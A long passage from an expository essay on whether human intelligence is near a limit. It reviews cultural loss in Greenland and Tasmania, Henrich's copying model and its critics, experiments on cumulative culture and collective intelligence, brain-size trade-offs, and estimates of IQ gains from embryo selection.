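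In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their kayaks around 1900 were still more like the broad ones of Baffin Island than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they learned from the visitors rather than reinventing the boat.

They had gone without these tools for about 40 years, although they remembered them. This is stronger evidence than Franklin's voyage that people with ordinary human brains can need a technology, know it is possible and still fail to recreate it. It also suggests that human intelligence has room to improve. Someone who remembered roughly what a kayak looked like already had much of the information needed to build one, so a much better mind might have managed it. We can't tell how much better it would have had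 to be, because the epidemic also left fewer people with time to experiment, and a badly made kayak can drown the person testing it.

### Tasmania and the mathematics of copying

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km away had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Some of the difference seems to come from Tasmanians losing tools they once had. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

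Henrich's model explains how a population could lose skills without becoming less intelligent. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short by an amount α. Learners also differ from each other, by an amount that depends on β, and a few are lucky enough to surpass the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

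Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from bad copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because the best of a thousand attempts is likely to be better than the best of ten. The gain grows slowly because of the natural logarithm, ln. Each doubling of the number of learners adds the same amount, about 0.69β.

If β is 1, a skill with an α of 7 will improve when more than about 620 people are learning it, but a harder skill with an α of 8 needs more than about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical craft, so the easier skill would have kept improving there while the harder one decayed. In a connected population with 4,000 learners, both would have improved.

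Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities. If they didn't, better learners would presumably make smaller errors, which would mean a lower α in his equation. Reducing α from 8 to 7 lowers the number of learners needed by a factor of about 2.7, so somewhat better minds could partly make up for a much smaller population. This is another reason why a society's technology is a poor measure of either its people's intelligence or their number.

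Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians simply made sensible choices for their climate. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept out the cold better than clothing, and seals and birds may have made fish unnecessary. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Its climate is similar or harsher, and its people also hunted seals and birds, but they used bows, nets and barbed spears. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

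### Bigger populations and better tools

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and the history. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians were still making harder things, including woven baskets and canoes, when Europeans arrived. If they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, imperfect copying is a poor explanation for the loss. However, Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts.

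Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if children learn only from a parent. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a published reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 paper had already covered this case. If learners copy the expert only a fraction p of the time, and otherwise copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change becomes slower, but the number of learners needed stays the same unless p is exactly zero. Field studies suggest that p is above zero. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys usually learn from their parents first but also from great elephant hunters.

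The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so it doesn't answer the objection about bone points. The model may be sound even if Tasmania is a bad example of it. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues say that they objected to using population size to explain the archaeological record, and never claimed that it was irrelevant to culture.

Islands that people settled separately offer a broader test. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. The largest was Hawaii, with 275,000 people. They found that smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. They measured complexity by counting each tool's parts; Ridley, in a newspaper column on the study, explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part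 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Ten societies is a small sample, and larger societies also tend to have specialists. Vaesen and colleagues object that a full-time canoe-builder gets more practice than someone who has to do everything, which could produce better tools even without Henrich's mechanism.

A larger study found a similar result for people who produce their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools among 40 groups, and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Among hunter-gatherers, however, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does. People who could go hungry after a failed hunt have good reason to make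 elaborate weapons.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight adequate tests, only two of which supported an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues answer that several of the tests that found no support reused the same or very similar data, and that all of them measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people share information, and a census doesn't show that if neighbouring groups trade and intermarry. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody recorded how often most of these groups met. The result may also depend on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less if complexity means how far a tool's parts depend on each other. Experiments with groups of different sizes avoid some of these problems, but their results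 also conflict.

People with similar brains ended up with very different technology, whether the cause was population, risk or specialisation. This debate therefore matters little to the question of how intelligent humans are.

### People without particular mental tools

Severely neglected children grow up with almost no culture, but they also miss other things that a growing brain needs. The best-known case is Genie, a Californian girl whom the authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her tied up in a room for most of her life, and she had hardly heard anyone speak. She later learned many words but never normal grammar. She had also gone without affection, exercise and proper food, and researchers couldn't rule out that she had been born with a disability. We can therefore learn little from her case about an ordinary brain without culture, because her brain was almost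 certainly affected by more than the lack of culture.

Adults who lack one cultural tool but have otherwise lived fairly normal lives are more informative. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues published a study of four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. They communicated through *homesign*, gestures they had developed themselves. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. When they used their fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were reliable up to three, but often slightly off for larger numbers. They made similar mistakes when they only had to match one set of objects with another, so the problem wasn't just communicating the answer.

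Even exact counting therefore appears to depend on something that most people get from others. Four people are a small sample, and they lacked a whole language as well as number words, so the study can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that nobody could invent counting alone. Somebody must have taken the first steps, perhaps by cutting notches in a stick, but none of these four adults had, even though they saw other people use numbers every day.

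These cases show that individuals without the right culture fall far short of what people normally achieve. They don't show where the upper limit is, because they only compare humans who had more help with humans who had less. A far more intelligent mind might also have starved on King William Island, or it might have learned to hunt seals in a week. Even people with the most cultural help may not have reached the limit of their own brains. Before anyone had invented counting, a visitor who tested people's sense of number could have concluded that the human brain can't reliably tell nine from ten. The visitor would have mistaken the lack of a tool for a biological limit, and we could be making the same mistake about things people find impossible today.

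## Laboratory experiments on individual and shared problem solving

In a laboratory, researchers can choose what participants know at the start and whom they can copy, which nobody could control on King William Island. They can also give the same task to animals that never had a culture like ours. But they have to use tasks that take hours instead of decades, and most of their participants are volunteers with no special training.

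### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of why humans can do so much more than apes. If humans just have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at everything by a similar margin. If humans mainly have special skills for learning from other people, young children should do much better than apes at social tasks but about as well at physical ones, at least before school changes how they think.

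The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, for example, or learn from a demonstration. Some of the results were:

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
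|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The averages fit the second explanation well, but the results of the individual physical tasks fit it less closely. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick, while children were better at the causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

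Guessing also makes the physical scores closer together than the abilities they measure. Participants could succeed by chance in about 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On a two-choice task, someone who knows the answer in 36 of 100 trials and guesses in the rest will score 68% on average, while someone who knows it in 50 will score 75%. Guessing therefore halves the difference between them, from 14 percentage points to 7.

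The experiment shows that toddlers are exceptionally good at learning from people, but it can't show how well an adult human brain would do without culture, because it compared two-year-olds with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. The researchers chose such young children because older ones have learned to count and read. Testing older children wouldn't separate the effects of learning from those of brain development either, because children's brains are developing while they learn these things.

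The tasks may also be too easy to reveal differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These animals may really be about equally intelligent, but they would also score similarly if the tests were too easy, just as chess grandmasters and beginners would at noughts and crosses.

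### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Chimpanzees can beat people at some mental tasks. In a 2007 study, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested chimpanzees that had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, before white squares covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu touched the squares in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

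The students had much less practice than Ayumu. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task became as accurate as he was. Two people are a very small sample, but even one would be enough to show that the 40% scored by students new to the task wasn't the human limit. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees, so we can infer little about his species from his score.

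### A box with three stages

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on their own earlier successes. They made a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Participants had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, and then turn a dial. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53 hours. Children aged three and four had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

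The children explained the box to each other, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, while the other animals did little or none of this. Children who received more of this help got further, which suggests the help mattered. But the researchers didn't assign it at random, so popular or attentive children may have had other advantages. The children had also grown up with buttons and dials, and they worked for stickers while the animals worked for food.

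The researchers had built all three solutions into this box, so succeeding with it didn't require improving on a human invention. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an experiment in which children had to produce the improvements themselves. They worked in a chain, and each child after the first received information from earlier ones before starting to build. The constructions didn't get better along the chain. Small children may therefore be excellent at acquiring culture before they are good at adding to it.

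### Does improvement require understanding?

Adults do improve what they inherit, and psychologists have argued about how. Their dispute continues the one over Pinker's cognitive niche and Boyd's cultural niche, but the example is now a wheel instead of a kayak.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as quickly as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. A wheel is easier to spin when its weights are near the hub, and it can get a better start when its weight is off-centre. People who know only one of these principles will miss the best arrangement.

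The experiment went as follows:

1. The first person in a chain had five attempts and saw how fast the wheel went each time.
2. The next person saw the first person's last two arrangements and their speeds, and then had five attempts of their own.
3. This continued until five people had taken part, each representing a generation.
4. Everyone also looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster, as a test of understanding.

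The wheels got faster as the chains went on, but people's predictions did not improve. In a second set of chains, participants could also write a theory for the next person, but this didn't produce faster wheels or better understanding overall. Many theories covered only one of the two principles, and people who inherited such a theory tended to neglect the other. A bad explanation can evidently be worse than none, because it stops people from exploring.

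In 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their version, understanding improved along with the wheels. They argue that such gains depend on *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on each other, and that other people's wheels are useful mainly as a source of ideas to reason about. But if speed and understanding rise together, either could be causing the other. Someone who inherits a fast wheel could learn some physics by changing it and watching what happens.

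The two sides may also mean different things by "understanding". *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, which critiques the method, describes one camp as allowing that people can reason technically without explicit causal understanding. People might sense that moving one weight inwards will help the wheel in front of them, but be unable to judge two wheels they have never seen.

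If each of the four weights can sit in any of 12 positions, there are 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. A chain of five people tries only 25, so something must have guided their search. But the guidance could be very simple. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of such experiments, reports that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough, as in Boyd's example of the bow.

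How much reasoning researchers find depends partly on the task they choose. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, no principle connected an artefact's design with its performance, so people could learn only from their own or others' trials. When making a basket, by contrast, people can see roughly what will hold together. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, participants managed to make baskets for the first time, and even those who worked alone improved their designs. The researchers took this as a sign that people were reasoning about causes.

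*The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* reports that brain areas associated with technical reasoning became active while people watched someone make a tool or teach toolmaking. This supports a middle position, that learning from others and thinking about objects may be parts of the same activity. But the brain scans don't show that this thinking improved anyone's tools.

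Understanding is probably most useful when circumstances change. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, people can succeed by copying a method they don't understand, but they may be stuck if the usual materials run out or the tool has to do a new job. In its example, taken from Plato, a traveller who knows why a certain road leads to Larissa is better off than one who knows only that it does. The wheel experiment didn't test this, since everybody had the same wheel and track throughout.

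### Larger groups

Henrich's model predicts that larger groups will improve difficult skills that smaller ones lose. Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 by having several hundred men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over 15 rounds, they chose which to make and could look at how others in their group had made theirs. The larger groups improved the arrowhead and were better at preserving the net, which tended to deteriorate in the smaller groups.

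The players could see how well each method had scored, so they could easily tell whom to copy, but a young hunter can't always tell whether a man with plenty of meat has a better bow, a better eye or better luck. The groups also kept the same members throughout, whereas Henrich's model describes what happens when one generation replaces another.

Other experiments don't show the same advantage. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen reported that people who folded paper aeroplanes did no better when they had more predecessors to learn from. A paper aeroplane may be simple enough to learn from one good example, in which case extra examples add little. This fits Henrich's model, in which easier skills need fewer learners.

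The review of experimental designs reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in groups that are larger or only partly connected. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd studied groups of six who had to discover and combine ingredients for a remedy. When all the players could see each other's work, they tended to settle on the same line of discovery. Partly separated players explored different lines and could combine the results later. So if civilisation combines minds badly, as Yudkowsky says, connecting everyone more closely won't necessarily fix it.

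### Smart groups or smart members

Psychologists have also asked whether a group can have its own intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to summarise this tendency as a single number, *g*, or general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues applied the same method to groups. According to the abstract quoted in G-Node's *Science supports common sense*, they studied 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups' tasks included brainstorming, planning a shopping trip and solving visual puzzles.

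Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, about as much as *g* does in tests of individuals. Woolley's team called this factor *c*, for collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the group members' intelligence, and more closely related to their ability to read other people's emotions and to how evenly they shared the conversation. The paper also reports that the ability to read minds predicted success equally well in groups that met online and in person.

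Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested the idea again in three studies with 312 people and got almost the opposite result. Members' individual IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences in group performance. The group tasks were closer to ordinary IQ questions, such as finding missing letters and completing patterns, so members' IQs probably mattered more than they would in a task like planning a shopping trip.

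Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined the available studies to compare how well a group's collective intelligence and its members' average IQ predicted its performance on a later, separate task. The correlation with performance was 0.26 for collective intelligence and 0.06 for average IQ. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so collective intelligence accounted for only about 7% of the variation between groups, and average IQ for less than half of 1%.

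The comparison is less favourable to collective intelligence than it looks. The figure for IQ came from only five samples, while three earlier and larger reviews give an average correlation of 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also found that Woolley's team and its associates had reproduced *c* every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least partly. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect correlations of the expected size.

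Two groups can also have the same average IQ but different spreads of scores. Three people with IQs of 114, 115 and 116 average 115, as do three with 100, 115 and 130, but the second group has someone who may solve a problem that nobody in the first group can. Whether that helps the group depends on the task and on whether the others listen.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. How well a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by the skill of individual members and the make-up of the group. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't the independent confirmation that Rowe and colleagues had asked for. She also co-wrote *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a reanalysis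 that divides the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams* reports another review, which found that a single factor fitted only well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles.

Groups can do better than their members even without talking. Rowe and colleagues describe a study by Michal Kosinski and others in which people took a visual IQ test alone and a computer took the most common answer to each question from random sets of them. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, but sets of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and four people out of 12 know the right one while the rest guess. On average the right answer gets five votes and each wrong answer gets one, so the right answer usually wins even though two thirds of the people guessed. This works only if mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. If a question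 has one tempting wrong answer, adding people makes the group more likely to choose it.

Members' ability and the way they work together can both help a group solve problems, and how much each helps depends on the task. Everyone involved was human, as in the Manhattan Project, so these experiments do not establish a limit on individual or collective intelligence.

### What other animals can learn from each other

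Two experiments published in 2024 challenged the idea, long held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't have invented themselves. According to the *zone of latent solutions* hypothesis, apes that appear to copy a skill may be reinventing it. For example, seeing another ape with nuts and a stone might draw a chimpanzee's attention to them, but the chimpanzee would still work out how to crack the nuts by itself.

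van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a food dispenser in each of two enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, though in both groups they once got at the peanuts by breaking off the lid. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill.

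All 14 had watched somebody succeed at least nine times. One chimpanzee, Rachel, learned after nine demonstrations, while another, Renate, watched 406 and never learned. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tried the box sooner and solved it faster once they started. This suggests they had learned something from watching beyond the fact that the box was interesting. But the researchers had also moved the box for the second phase and handed out the rewards themselves, so the demonstrations weren't the only change. They say further work is needed to establish exactly what the chimpanzees copied.

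Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an insect. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward in itself, and then push a red one. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab as well. Yet 5 of 15 bees that foraged beside a trained demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever getting that extra reward.

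All five bees that learned to open the box had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement, while none of the five whose partners made two separate pushes learned to do it. The successful bees may have followed a demonstrator so closely that they made the same movement, which would require much less thought than the word "imitation" usually suggests. Bridges and colleagues also can't rule out that one bee in a million would find the solution alone.

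Animals don't learn every skill they are shown. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees from the same Zambian sanctuary failed to learn from human demonstrations. Four adults are too few to show what the species can do, and they may have paid less attention to humans than they would to other chimpanzees.

Whether the bees and the dispenser-using chimpanzees showed cumulative culture depends on the definition. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* includes one definition that requires a population's skills to become more complex as it adds innovations, and another that stresses that no individual could invent the results alone. The animals came close to meeting the second definition but not the first, because humans designed the solutions and trained the demonstrators, and no bee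 or chimpanzee added a step for others to build on.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is special because it is *open-ended*, not because it accumulates. They point out that leafcutter ants have cultivated fungus for millions of years. A new queen starts her colony with fungus from her mother's nest, and the cultivated fungus now differs from its wild relatives. But the ants' way of life has stayed within narrow bounds, while humans keep adding new kinds of tools and ideas. Morgan and Feldman think this open-endedness depends on our ability to follow and combine long sequences of steps, some nested inside others.

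If this proposal is right, human culture may have no fixed upper limit even if each human brain does. But a culture with a very distant limit would look just like one with no limit. Humans have had writing for only about 5,000 years, which is too short a record to tell whether additions to culture will ever stop. The proposal also leaves open whether another kind of mind could handle longer sequences than we can and so build a culture that humans couldn't follow.

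### From puzzle boxes to bombs

Bridges and colleagues give splitting the atom as an example of something no one could do alone. Their bees also learned something they apparently couldn't discover alone, but the bees' task took two pushes, while the physicists needed decades of results from several countries. A short experiment can show that a process such as selective copying exists, but not how much of a much longer history it explains.

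The wheel task also gave people unusually good feedback, since after every attempt they saw a number that showed whether they had done better. With such feedback, many small trials can take the place of insight. This is probably a good model of how the Greenland kayak improved, since a hunter soon notices whether his boat keeps straight. It is a worse model of how the atomic bomb was developed. Half the necessary uranium doesn't produce half an explosion, so nobody could have reached a working weapon by repeatedly testing designs and keeping the one that exploded slightly better. Physicists could tell that they were getting closer because they knew from theory that they should count neutrons.

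The internet is somewhere in between. Engineers could connect a few computers, see what failed and change the rules, as they did when their first protocol turned out to be bad for speech. But people had designed those computers, and the engineers understood a good deal about how they worked. They used trial and error to choose among several sensible ideas, and wouldn't have arrived at a protocol by making random changes to a program.

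Laboratory tasks have one advantage over real inventions for studying limits, because a computer can try all 20,736 wheels, find the fastest and measure exactly how much people could still improve. But that measurement applies only to the wheel task, and the participants were beginners with five attempts each. Just by practising, two people reached roughly twice the students' accuracy at Ayumu's number task. The physicists at Los Alamos had trained for years before they arrived, so what volunteers achieve in an afternoon is likely to be well below what a human brain can do.

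## Brains, genes and differences between people

A brain's cells and wiring limit what training can achieve. Biologists have worked out the trade-offs of making a brain larger, faster or more densely packed, and their results are the main evidence that human intelligence might be near a biological limit. Geneticists and psychologists have studied why people differ in ability, which gives some idea of how much better a human brain could be.

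### Larger brains, faster signals, smaller cells

An elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's, yet honeybees navigate about as well as mammals do. The journalist Douglas Fox uses this comparison in Scientific American to show that a bigger brain has drawbacks as well as benefits. For example, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a bee's.

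Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and thicker axons carry them faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases the speed by only about 40%. At that rate, doubling the speed would take an axon four times as wide, with four times the energy use and 16 times the cross-section. Larger brains also need longer axons. In species with larger brains, wiring takes up a larger share of the brain, and each neuron is connected to a smaller share of the others.

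Smaller neurons would sit closer together, but they would be less reliable. A neuron produces electrical pulses by opening valves in its membrane, called ion channels. Heat makes single channels open or shut at random, so a neuron needs many of them to produce a clear signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to carry a usable signal at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

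Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are close to a physical limit, but he expects the brain as a whole to face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit like the speed of light. People differ in how their brains are wired, and in 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that those whose brain areas communicate along shorter paths tend to have higher IQs. This doesn't prove that the wiring caused the higher scores. If the wiring did cause them, most people's brains could work better without any change to the neurons themselves.

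Fox also reports a reason to think the basic design has little room for improvement. Bees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and some kinds of memory have the same basic arrangement. When separate lines of evolution arrive at the same solution, it is often a good one. But all these animals inherited neurons, and natural selection could only modify them, so the arrangement may be the best one possible with neurons and still not the best one possible for thinking.

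### Brain size and the number of neurons

In 2014, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman described a model in which a brain's processing capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 2.6 times the human average of about 1,350. In a larger brain, the extra wiring and signal delays would outweigh the benefit of more neurons. The estimate is rough because no primate has ever had a brain that large, so Hofman had to extrapolate.

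Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is important for language and planning. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion are in its cortex.

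Primates fit many neurons into a small space because neurons are hardly bigger in large primate brains than in small ones. According to Fox, a rodent with 100 billion neurons, the older estimate for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with about the number of neurons expected for its size. If she is right, a somewhat larger primate brain should have more neurons, and the neuron counts provide no evidence that primate brains can't grow larger than ours.

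More neurons needn't mean more intelligence. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. Among people, brain size is only weakly correlated with IQ. In a 2015 review, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues estimated the correlation at about 0.24, which means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ.

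### Food, birth and other trade-offs

The energy available from food also limits brain size. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain's 86 billion use a little over 500. An ape with a human-sized body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating if its food were raw. They suggest that our ancestors overcame this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest.

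The brain uses the most energy in childhood. Fox reports that it takes about 65% of a newborn's resting energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's bodies grow most slowly at about the age when their brains use the most energy, which suggests that the brain and bodily growth compete for energy. Energy may also limit the size of the brain at birth. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that pregnancy ends mainly because the mother can no longer supply a growing fetus with enough energy, rather than because a larger head wouldn't fit through her pelvis.

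In "Why Aren't We Smarter Already?" (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that having more of a useful mental ability is not always better, because it can come at the expense of another. Stimulants that improve attention tend to help people who concentrate badly, but can make people who already concentrate well do worse. Someone who is never distracted may also miss something important. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who could recall long lists years later but had trouble following the meaning of a story, because every word called up vivid images.

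Such trade-offs can't be very strong across the normal range of ability. If being good at one kind of thinking usually made people worse at others, psychologists wouldn't find the general factor, *g*, in test scores. Hills and Hertwig's argument is more convincing for single abilities pushed to an extreme than for general intelligence.

Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg replied to this kind of argument in 2009, in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They accept that anyone who proposes to improve the brain should explain why natural selection hasn't already done it, and they describe three kinds of good answer:

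- Conditions have changed. Extra neurons were a danger when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries have more than enough to eat.
- Natural selection favours reproduction, which is not the same as what people value. A gene that made someone a better mathematician would not spread unless it also led to more surviving children.
- Selection works slowly and by small steps. It may not have had time to produce an improvement, or the intermediate steps may have been harmful.

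The first answer works well for food and birth. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, 10% more neurons would use about 50 extra kilocalories a day, less than a slice of bread, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal. But the answer doesn't work for ion channels, which are as noisy now as they were in the Stone Age. So some limits on human intelligence came from how our ancestors lived, while others still apply to any brain made of neurons.

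### Combinations that nobody has had

Genetics gives us a way to investigate how much better a human brain could be without a new design. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Estimates for IQ vary with age and method, but many fall between 50% and 80%. No single gene accounts for much of this variation. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and everyone has a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones.

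Suppose 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies of each place, one from each parent, so the number of helpful copies a person has is like the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses. The average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 22. The highest total among eight billion people would be roughly 1,140, or 57%. A person with all 2,000 helpful copies would be almost 45 standard deviations above the average. There are about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible genetic combinations, so almost none has ever existed.

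How good the unused combinations would be depends on what the variants do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that new harmful mutations enter the population in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them. People may therefore differ partly because some have more damage than others. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If most "helpful" variants are just undamaged ones, someone who had them all would have the first human brain without this damage. It might be far better than any brain so far, but any further improvement would have to come from something other than removing harmful mutations.

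### The best of ten

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much people could gain by choosing among embryos produced by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Their best-known figure takes two steps to work out:

1. Brothers and sisters differ genetically. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, and half of the genetic variance is between siblings, the standard deviation among siblings from genes alone is √(15² × ½ × ½), or 7.5 points.
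2. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.54 by 7.5 gives 11.5 points.

The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports a simulation of ten million couples, with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among each couple's embryos. Choosing the best of 10 embryos gives an average gain of 11.5 points, which the post equates with the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Each additional embryo helps less. The same calculation gives a gain of 18.8 points for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000.

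All these figures are calculated as if someone could read the genetic differences perfectly. In practice, geneticists use a *polygenic score*, which adds up a person's variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a large earlier study. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* describes a widely used score, based on about 270,000 people, that predicts about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence.

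Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested how much choosing embryos by such a score could raise IQ. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the embryo with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points. The gain rises with the square root of the variance explained, so a score that explained four times as much would double the ten-embryo gain to about 6 points.

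The result for any one child would be very uncertain. Without selection, 95% of children would fall within about 29 points of the expected value. With a predicted gain of 3 points, the range would run from about 26 points below that value to 32 above it. Karavani and colleagues could test the method in real families only for height. These families had an average of ten adult children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families.

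### Ceilings and newer scores

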